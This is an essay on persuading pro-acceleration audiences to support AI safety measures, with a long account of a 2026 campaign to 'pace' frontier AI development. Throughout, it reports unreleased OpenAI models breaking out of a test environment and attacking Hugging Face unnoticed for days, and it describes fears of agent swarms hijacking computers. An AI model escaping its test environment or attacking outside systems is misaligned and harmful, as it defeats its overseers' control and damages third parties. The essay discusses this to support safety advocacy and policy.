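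To find out whether a change lasts, she has to ask again a month or two later without repeating the message. Many participants won't answer. If half drop out, she needs to start with 17,400 accelerationists to detect a three-point rise at the later date, which means screening 348,000 people. The people who reply may also be those who cared most, so she should check whether equal numbers dropped out of each group and whether those dropouts had similar views at the start.

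Actions are harder to fake, so Ana could offer participants a chance to write to their legislator or give part of their payment to a group that tests AI systems, and record how many do. Schiff and Schiff did a modest version of this when they counted clicks and webinar registrations. But few people take such steps, so a test may again need thousands of participants. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 people per group.

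A message can have a lasting effect on behaviour and still be dishonest. In the comments on Gates and Burns's study, one person worried that such research would lead advocates to choose arguments because they convince people, whether or not they are true. Another replied that they would be happy for the other side to use similar methods on them, provided nobody said anything untrue. Ana could ask participants afterwards what happened at Hugging Face and what remains unknown. If a message raises support by leaving people with a false picture of the incident, she should not use it.

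## Choosing the speaker and how bluntly to speak

Ben may dismiss an accurate account of the Hugging Face incident because it comes from Ana. He knows she wants to slow AI down, so he expects her to find the incident alarming. If an investor in AI startups gave him the same account with the same alarm, he would have more reason to listen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "surprising validator" for someone like this investor, whose opinion carries weight because listeners expected the opposite.

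### How much a surprising speaker helps

Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested the idea on a false rumour that President Obama's health reforms would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010 he randomly assigned about 1,600 Americans to read nothing, the rumour alone, or the rumour with a correction. Every correction quoted the American Medical Association and AARP, a group for older Americans. One version also quoted a Republican senator, John Isakson, and another also quoted a Democratic congressman. Half of those who read nothing rejected the rumour, compared with 58% of those who read the version quoting the Republican.

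The result is weaker than it sounds, because all three corrections worked about equally well in the full sample. Among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, the Republican's version did best with both parties, but its lead over the Democrat's could have been chance. A week later, the differences between the groups had shrunk too much to be statistically clear. Isakson had also helped draft the provision behind the rumour, so he was defending his own work as well as contradicting his party. Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, describes three later experiments on corrections from political allies, opponents and neutral sources. Corrections reduced belief in false claims, but far too little to offset the extra belief a claim gained by coming from someone in the reader's own party.

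None of these experiments was about AI. Anyone could check the rumour by reading the law, whereas nobody can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A techno-optimist who fears such a catastrophe can show other techno-optimists that the fear is compatible with their outlook, but that doesn't make the fear correct.

The blogger Andy Masley is upbeat, likes markets and thinks technology has made life enormously better. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options* (2026), he admits that he is drawn to beliefs about AI by "the type of guy I'd be" if he held them, and he wants to be as far as possible from the Unabomber. Someone drawn to beliefs in the same way may find it easier to consider the danger after hearing about it from a person they would like to resemble.

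In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes how colleagues he respected led him to reconsider the subject. He had recorded a three-hour conversation about extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, but went on worrying more about climate change. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, asked him to advise a new institute. At a conference dinner, another mathematician gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he had been avoiding. He finished it within a day and thought it better than he had expected. Gowers was never an accelerationist, and he is still too uncertain to recommend a view.

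Validators can lose the standing with their own side that made them useful. After Liz Cheney, a conservative Republican, rejected Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election, her party removed her from its House leadership, and Republican voters in Wyoming then chose another candidate in the primary. An advocate who finds a sympathetic investor should let that person keep disagreeing with safety advocates in public. Dean Ball criticised SB 1047, which is partly why his support for pacing interests people who dislike regulation.

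Advocates themselves can also surprise people. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas advise people in AI disputes to speak up when they agree with the other side. They did not test this advice, but it is easy to try. If Ana thinks slow drug approvals kill people, she could tell Ben so.

### Praise that sounds sincere

The economist Noah Smith is a good example of a techno-optimist who warns of catastrophe. Introducing an essay by Fist and Khan in his newsletter, he wrote that he loves AI technology but sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two. His specific fear is that AI will design "superviruses", and he points out that it can already design viruses not found in nature. He thinks it may hardly matter whether a depressed individual, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI releases them. This avoids the argument about whether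 AI can want anything, which Andreessen's readers will otherwise raise. Smith had also stayed out of the debate over pacing, so he was not defending a policy he had already chosen.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in a July 2025 interview, saying that he and his company had often explained AI's benefits better than "people who call themselves optimists or accelerationists". Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei cares about these benefits because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years. Amodei's claim has some basis. In a 2024 essay he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he discussed which diseases this might end, whereas Andreessen's manifesto is much vaguer about medicine.

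But Amodei also sells AI. Nvidia responded to the interview by accusing him of lobbying for regulatory capture, and conservatives in the July 2026 dial test were unmoved by warnings from company heads, including his. Ana could use his account of the value of faster medical progress without relying on his authority.

Praise of AI is easier to believe if the speaker has also praised it when they weren't asking for anything. It helps if the praise is specific and the speaker accepts what follows from it. Someone who says AI will speed up medicine should want faster clinical trials, and should correct an ally who exaggerates how much water data centres use. A sentence about "enormous potential" before ten minutes on the dangers sounds like a tactic, because the speaker could cut it without changing the rest of the talk. A speaker who sees few benefits shouldn't pretend to see more.

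People also react badly when they notice that somebody is trying to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to read about a political campaign contacting someone. Some read that the campaign wanted to inform them, and others that it wanted to change their minds. In both countries, people found the persuasive approach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, and trusted the organisation behind it less. They also disliked approaches from chatbots, so Ana should probably write to Ben herself. Hiding her purpose would be dishonest, but she can give him the evidence, tell him what she wants and accept that he may not agree.

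### How blunt to be

Safety advocates disagree about how plainly to state their worst fears. Nate Soares, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), argues that many of them are too timid. He thinks that when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, listeners notice and treat the belief as shameful. At one dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggested that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could begin in as little as three years. Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you believe, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can annoy people.

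His best evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Distant acquaintances, including the economist Ben Bernanke, were also enthusiastic. But cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Of these groups, people who work in AI probably have the most in common with accelerationists. An endorsement also doesn't show that the book changed the endorser's mind.

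Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its veto. The friend thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask only for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both views. But he makes the bill sound milder than it was, since it would also have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. And its investor opponents already knew the argument about extinction, which Andreessen had rejected at length the year before.

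Katja Grace, who led the 2024 survey of AI researchers, gives reasons for telling the public about the danger but no evidence about which words work. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that failing to stop dangerous AI would be far worse than stopping too much. Grace doubts that a halt would last forever, and compares people who fear this to someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. An accelerationist will probably cite the long ban on supersonic flight over land as a counterexample. That reply is worth hearing because it moves the discussion to whether a restriction would end and who could end it.

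By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting with shared values, listening first, using real incidents and avoiding hyperbole. It offers no evidence that this works better. Message tests give some support, since extinction ranked last among six themes in one of them, but a low ranking doesn't show that mentioning extinction makes people trust the speaker less. The guide is also blunter than Soares's critique might suggest, since it recommends saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk" because more people will understand it.

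Jacob Coxon spoke bluntly when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, reports a wave of questions from people who rarely talked about AI, although he is sure that it won't exterminate us. The warnings did not persuade Franzen (2026), who followed the subject closely and, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, remained more afraid of people using AI to hurt other people.

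There was also a backlash. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes long social media threads that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston thinks industry insiders and political groups amplified the threads, but acknowledges that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Coxon's bluntness seems to have both reached newcomers and provoked opponents. The audience at the Harvard lecture split similarly between newcomers and self-described experts.

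The two camps agree on more than they seem to, because a speaker can state a frightening belief plainly and still ask for something modest. Soares is right that this combination looks suspicious if the speaker doesn't explain it. Ana can explain it by saying that she thinks the risk is 20%, would like development to slow down, and is asking for incident reports because Ben could want them too. Being blunt also means giving one's own estimate, so someone who thinks the risk is 2% should say 2% rather than speak with Soares's confidence.

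Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't. This is likely to go badly with an accelerationist, who can cite Yann LeCun in reply. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and disagrees with both about the risk of extinction from AI.

### Labels

"Doomer" and "decel", short for decelerationist, let people dismiss an argument without answering it. Amodei says he gets very angry when people call him a doomer. In the same interview, he called some doomers' claim that nobody can build AI safely "intellectually and morally unserious". That remark may reassure techno-optimists, but it dismisses the people who make the claim in the same way he resents being dismissed.

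Labels also hide differences that matter in a conversation. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides. Someone who wants audits but opposes a pause could be a decel to one person and an accelerationist to another. Ana shouldn't call Ben an accelerationist unless he uses the word himself, and if he calls her a doomer, she can tell him her estimate of the risk and ask for his. Opening with "I'm not a doomer" may be unwise, because Berinsky found some evidence that repeating a false rumour strengthens it, and repeating a label to deny it might have the same effect.

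### Warnings that did not come true

Accelerationists often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI held back the largest version in February 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It did not predict a catastrophe, and it described the decision as an experiment that it would review. By the time it released the largest version that November, it had found no strong evidence of misuse, though later models showed that the fear of machine-written spam and fake news was reasonable. An advocate can concede that the caution was probably unnecessary for GPT-2 itself and still correct anyone who says that OpenAI expected a catastrophe.

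In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The prediction failed, and by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than it had when he spoke. Hinton then said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Anyone who cites his warnings about extinction should know this story, because a well-informed opponent will know it too.

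People who reassured the public have made bad forecasts too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls that in 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that bigger models would overcome errors such as failing to add one trophy to two. The next generation of models answered correctly. Alexander also calls Pinker's writing dishonourable and jokes about challenging him to a duel. Readers who admire Pinker may remember the insult better than the forecasts, which would have been damaging enough on their own.

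The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against the risk. If the chance of extinction is 10% over 20 years, spread evenly, there is a 98% chance that the first three years will pass safely. But a speaker who makes only that prediction can't be proved wrong for a very long time, as Andreessen complains. Ana should add predictions that could fail sooner, such as how many serious escapes from test environments companies will report next year, and tell Ben if she gets them wrong.

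### Mixed messages

Listeners also compare what people say with what they do. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the industry leaders who signed that year's extinction statement believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, Oliver (2026) complains of leaders who, often in the same interview, accept that the threat is real, insist on racing China and then ask someone to slow everything down. These positions can be consistent, since an executive may think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody more careless. But the executive has to say so, or the audience will assume that at least one of the statements is insincere.

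A person can also have an innocent reason for giving different numbers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. He has explained that his lower figures allow for the opinions of colleagues who worry less. But an advocate who gives the lower figure to investors and the higher one to activists is misleading both.

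### A test for honest framing

Before adapting a message, a speaker can ask whether they would be content for every audience to read every version. Ana can talk about engineered viruses to a security official and about monitoring to a software engineer, as long as she gives both the same estimate of the risk and the same account of what she wants. She would fail this test if she told investors that she wanted only incident reports but told donors that the reports were a first step towards a pause.

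The test applies in private too. Soares mentions members of Congress who praised his book privately but would not endorse it. They may have had good reasons. But an advocate who quotes such praise to one group and hides it from another asks people to rely on something they can't check. Withholding the recipe for a virus from everyone is different, because it gives no audience a false picture of what the speaker believes.

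Passing doesn't make a message true, because Ana could repeat the same mistake to everyone or leave the same awkward fact out of every version. She can catch some of these faults by giving Ben all the versions and asking what he would have wanted to know.

### One passage, rewritten

Suppose Ana has written this for a newsletter whose readers already share her fears:

> AI could kill everyone on Earth. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of this at 10% within 20 years and, on another occasion, at more than 50%. I put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI knew for days. Reckless companies are still racing to build more powerful and dangerous models. Congress must regulate them and make them report incidents like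 the one in July.

For Ben, she might write:

> I want AI to cure diseases that we can't, and I think it can. I also think there is a 20% chance it will cause a catastrophe this century, and it could kill everyone. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI knew for days. Companies are still racing to build more powerful and more dangerous models, and I think that is reckless. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% within 20 years and, on another occasion, at more than 50%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, thinks these fears are wrong. I want Congress to make companies report incidents like the one in July, so that other labs can look for the same fault. I would also like AI development to slow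 down, but you can support that requirement without agreeing with me about slowing down.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| She begins with cures | Ben learns that they share an aim; she should write this only if she would also tell the newsletter's readers |
| Her own estimate comes before Hinton's | Ben can question her about her number, but not Hinton about his |
| The incident comes before the expert | This order suits what the dial tests found about conservatives, though accelerationists may differ |
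| She explains what Hugging Face does | Ben can see that the models attacked an outside company |
| "Reckless" becomes her stated opinion | Ben can accept the facts and dispute the judgement |
| She mentions LeCun | Ben would probably mention him anyway, and might wonder why she hadn't |
| She replaces "regulate" with the reports and their purpose | Ben can weigh one measure instead of imagining a new agency |
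| She admits that she wants a slowdown | He would otherwise find out later and trust her less |

If she has to shorten the passage, she can cut Hinton and LeCun together, because her argument doesn't depend on either. She should keep her 20% estimate and the last sentence, since Ben needs both to understand what he is being asked to support and who is asking.

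## The 2026 campaign to pace AI development

In the summer of 2026, employees of the AI companies began the largest recent attempt to persuade people who favour fast AI development to support a safety measure. Like Ana, they had to decide how much to ask for and how openly to say they wanted a slowdown.

### The July letter

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by August. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

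They began with the hope that AI would help create "a dramatically better future". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

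Someone could sign the statement without thinking that anyone should use the tools yet. It doesn't mention extinction, set a limit or propose an agency, so people signed it for quite different reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted it to become common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thought an effort backed by the United States was essential to the liberties of the free world. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The campaign's website printed these comments below the statement, so an accelerationist who suspected that the modest request concealed a larger one could check the signatories' reasons there.

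Pacing also had support outside the companies, including from Dean Ball, the policy analyst who proposed private auditors. Ball's own *Biography* describes him as the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so it is hard to dismiss him as an opponent of progress. His support is consistent with his optimism about AI, because someone can want the option of slowing down and expect never to need it. Advocates who quote him should mention that he also advises METR, the evaluator that Amodei later suggested placing inside AI companies.

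### Pacing and pausing

Pacing AI development means limiting how fast models improve, for example by requiring a testing period between one model and the next, whereas pausing it means stopping the training of more capable models for a time.

In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic asked for the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Quartz, 2026). The July signatories dropped the word "pause". They did not explain why, but Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company that is still training models can endorse pacing without promising to stop. The word "pause" would also have reminded people of the March 2023 open letter, which asked for a halt of at least six months that no leading lab carried out.

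Amodei argues that the 2023 request made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is at least an attempt to answer the common complaint that supporters of a slowdown can't say how they would use the extra time.

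Pacing is different from pausing, but a strict enough pace would amount to a pause. If companies had to satisfy evaluators before training each new model, and the evaluators were never satisfied, training would stop. An accelerationist can therefore reasonably ask supporters of pacing how much they want to slow AI development.

Journalists soon blurred the distinction anyway. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7, said the employees had urged the government to slow AI development, when they had asked for the means to slow it.

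### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration, said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its training because of it. The day after the letter came out, he told reporters he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials.

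Many more people heard about the danger on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on social media. Johnston reports that the thread had 173 million views by late that month. He also cites polling from Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's salience, or how much it was on people's minds, had risen more in a week than in the previous year. The poll doesn't show that people agreed with Coxon.

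Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He began with the cures he hopes for, mentioning his own recovery from an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had shown that a swarm of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

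He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
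3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously the problem of checking that they comply.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, and within two days headlines such as *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) presented the three as allies. Their agreement surprised people because they are bitter competitors.

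David Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow themselves down. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days and, according to Johnston, also posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". An administration had an economic reason to be wary, since Axios had reported in July that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. An official might fear that a slowdown would shrink people's savings, including those of people who have never used a chatbot.

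### The antitrust lawsuit

Sacks's suggestion avoids Amodei's second step, the one that would deal with competition. A company that slows down alone breaks no law but may lose customers to its rivals. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may violate antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Amodei therefore wanted the government to grant a narrow waiver for safety talks, but Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

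On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers treated company leaders' public support for slower development as an unlawful agreement. Under such an agreement, subscribers might wait longer for better models while paying the same price.

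The subscribers need to show that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a complaint must do more than say that competitors behaved alike and assert that they conspired. Three executives who praise the same idea in public may just share an opinion. But if the companies did make a deal, they would be unwise to rely on good intentions as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court rejected that defence and held that Congress, not an industry, decides whether competition is too dangerous.

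An accelerationist can use that ruling to argue that executives shouldn't settle the pace of AI among themselves. An advocate can accept the point and ask Congress to set the limit, or ask antitrust officials to explain what companies may discuss. Guidance from officials may be easier to get. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

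### Critics who want stronger rules

Other critics thought Amodei trusted the companies too much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic will revise any proposal that gets in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in the company. Karpf would rather have the government enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

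Karpf mainly criticizes the idea of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish the bank. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and will hardly want to offend a future employer. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it approved.

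Karpf is a little unfair to Amodei, who did ask governments to make the evaluators compulsory. The complaint about pay is harder to answer, but AI companies could pay for evaluators whom they don't choose and can't dismiss, as America's national banks do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises those banks, charges them fees and employs the examiners itself.

Libertarians may dislike giving a federal office that job. But Sacks had also said that auditors should be independent of the AI companies. He and Karpf disagree about almost everything else, so auditor independence is a good first topic with a listener who distrusts Anthropic.

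### The backlash

Soon after Coxon resigned, many accounts on X began attacking people who warned about AI. Johnston wanted to know whether this was sincere scepticism or an organised campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared. All nine had long been in use, and all became much more common right after the resignation.

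He found that much of the material came from, or spread through, accounts linked to one another, the AI industry and the White House. These included Andreessen Horowitz and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found frequent posters with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who saw warnings about AI as marketing.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, so he is not a neutral observer. But he published enough about his method for readers to judge it.

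His results show who was posting and when, but they can't establish that anyone coordinated the posts. If a thread gets 173 million views and thousands of people reply, many accounts will post more at the same time without any plan. People who work for the same investors will also tend to make the same arguments without being told to. Evidence of coordination would be something like a shared script, payments for particular posts, or many accounts publishing identical text within minutes of each other.

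Political organisations were also likely to be prominent in his sample, because he searched for people promoting the attacks and such organisations post far more than ordinary users. The sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Applying the same method to posts supporting Coxon would give a useful comparison. If safety groups and their donors were just as prominent there, the pattern would look like ordinary politics on both sides.

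The critics' arguments deserve an answer regardless of who spread them. They claimed that donors connected with effective altruism had paid for the alarm, and that it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic by burdening everyone else. They considered METR too close to the people it would inspect. They also argued that liability law already makes companies pay for the harm they do, so new rules would raise costs without improving safety. Some appealed to national independence, and the White House shared a Pentagon account's slogan that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

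The argument about donors, like the one about Andreessen's investments, is a reason to check what people say but not to dismiss it. The complaint about METR is more serious because people with no wish to protect the industry also make it, and calling it an industry talking point wouldn't answer it. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

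In November, Amodei replied to the argument about liability. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule, but he doesn't think lawsuits alone are enough. This should reassure a listener who fears that companies want regulation to protect them from lawsuits, but it won't persuade one who thinks courts are sufficient. It is better to talk with that person about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

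### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord on "Super Intelligence", the term he now wanted officials to use for AI. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

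The signatories could interpret it in opposite ways. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership, as if the matter were closed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone in the industry, said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

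The accord resembles the first of Amodei's steps but lacks the legal force he had wanted. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began attacking other organisations. Self-policing has no obvious remedy for that kind of failure.

### What the companies had done by December

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and reported on his company's progress. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He asked for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Unlike the many companies that want federal law to preempt state law, he wanted states to remain free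 to pass stronger laws in most areas.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | They have begun work, according to Amodei |
| Other companies do the same | Six companies signed an accord that calls for outside evaluators; no federal law requires them |
| Companies in democracies agree to limit the pace | No law sets a limit, and subscribers have sued over the public calls for one |
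| The United States coordinates with China | The two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on capabilities |
| Anthropic slows its own development | It postponed one training run and promised a waiting period |

The postponement is the clearest sign that Anthropic was willing to risk losing ground to competitors for its beliefs. Amodei said that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had forced the delay. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation, because a company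 short of chips might also postpone training. The embedded evaluators could make it more credible by confirming it.

Anthropic also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. As worded, the promise lets safety researchers use the new model immediately and doesn't require customers to wait, so an accelerationist who mainly wants better medicine loses very little.

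Fourteen days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. How much the difference matters depends on how fast AI can build its successor. The table gives the number of days between models if the company can't start work on each one until it is allowed to use the previous one.

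| Time to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 | 180 | 210 |
| 30 days | 44 | 90 | 120 |
| 1 day | 15 | 61 | 91 |

A 14-day wait slows progress only slightly when models take four months to build, but it would make progress fifteen times slower if AI could build its successor in a day. A waiting period fits what both sides want fairly well, because it has little effect unless AI development accelerates as much as safety advocates fear. The real slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because researchers could keep working with an older model during the wait.

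For people who want AI development to stop, the promise was almost an insult. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had taken Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will reach a critical level six model generations after it begins to improve itself. On that assumption, the 14-day waits Anthropic promised would add only 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time he said in September would greatly reduce the risk.

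In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei about liability and preemption but thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He objects to the assumption that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Amodei had also tried to reassure people who want speed, and his critics on the safety side reject some of what he wrote for them, such as his confidence that AI can be built safely.

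### Wording, speakers and timing

The July letter's modest request probably helped it attract senior people from rival companies. They could all support building the tools for a slowdown, though they would have disagreed about when to use them. It is harder to tell how much the word "pace" helped, because the public learned of the Hugging Face breach between Anthropic's June call for a possible pause and the July letter. Altman attributed part of his change of attitude to the breach. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the wording by describing the same measure to everyone but calling it "pacing" for a random half and "pausing" for the rest.

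The gentler word did little to soften the administration's reaction to Amodei's essay. He was honest in writing plainly that companies must slow down, and Sacks and Trump responded to that request. Advocates who want a slowdown can't expect a different verb to hide it from an attentive opponent. The letter's request for an international effort also gave some critics a chance to call the campaign globalist, but it may have been worth including for people who worry that American rules would leave China unrestrained.

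Two details of the essay probably made opposition harder to overcome. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, which made it easier for Sacks to accuse the companies of wanting a cartel. He also named METR, which gave opponents a particular organisation to attack, and Johnston thinks the essay is probably why they concentrated on such groups. Amodei could have proposed letting the government choose from several evaluators, which would also have met some of Karpf's objections.

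The speakers had a mixed effect. Company insiders know what their unreleased models can do, and Coxon gave up his job before he spoke, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic. But the executives who joined him were about to sell shares or raise money. Karpf saw a conflict between Amodei's warnings and his commercial plans, and Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for almost a year. According to Basu, Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That is more persuasive than another warning, though OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the same time.

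Timing is the hardest choice to judge. The letter came a week after a frightening incident, and the essay came four days after Coxon's thread, so both reached people who were already paying attention. Because these events were so close together, nobody can tell how much of the September rise in public concern came from the thread, the essay or the news coverage of both. October's AP-NORC poll also cannot show that the campaign had changed Americans' opinion of how fast AI was developing.

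There is little sign that the campaign converted committed accelerationists. Altman came closest to converting, after an attack by his company's models. By December the White House had endorsed outside evaluators, which Sacks had said he could accept, but it had not endorsed any limit on the speed of AI development.
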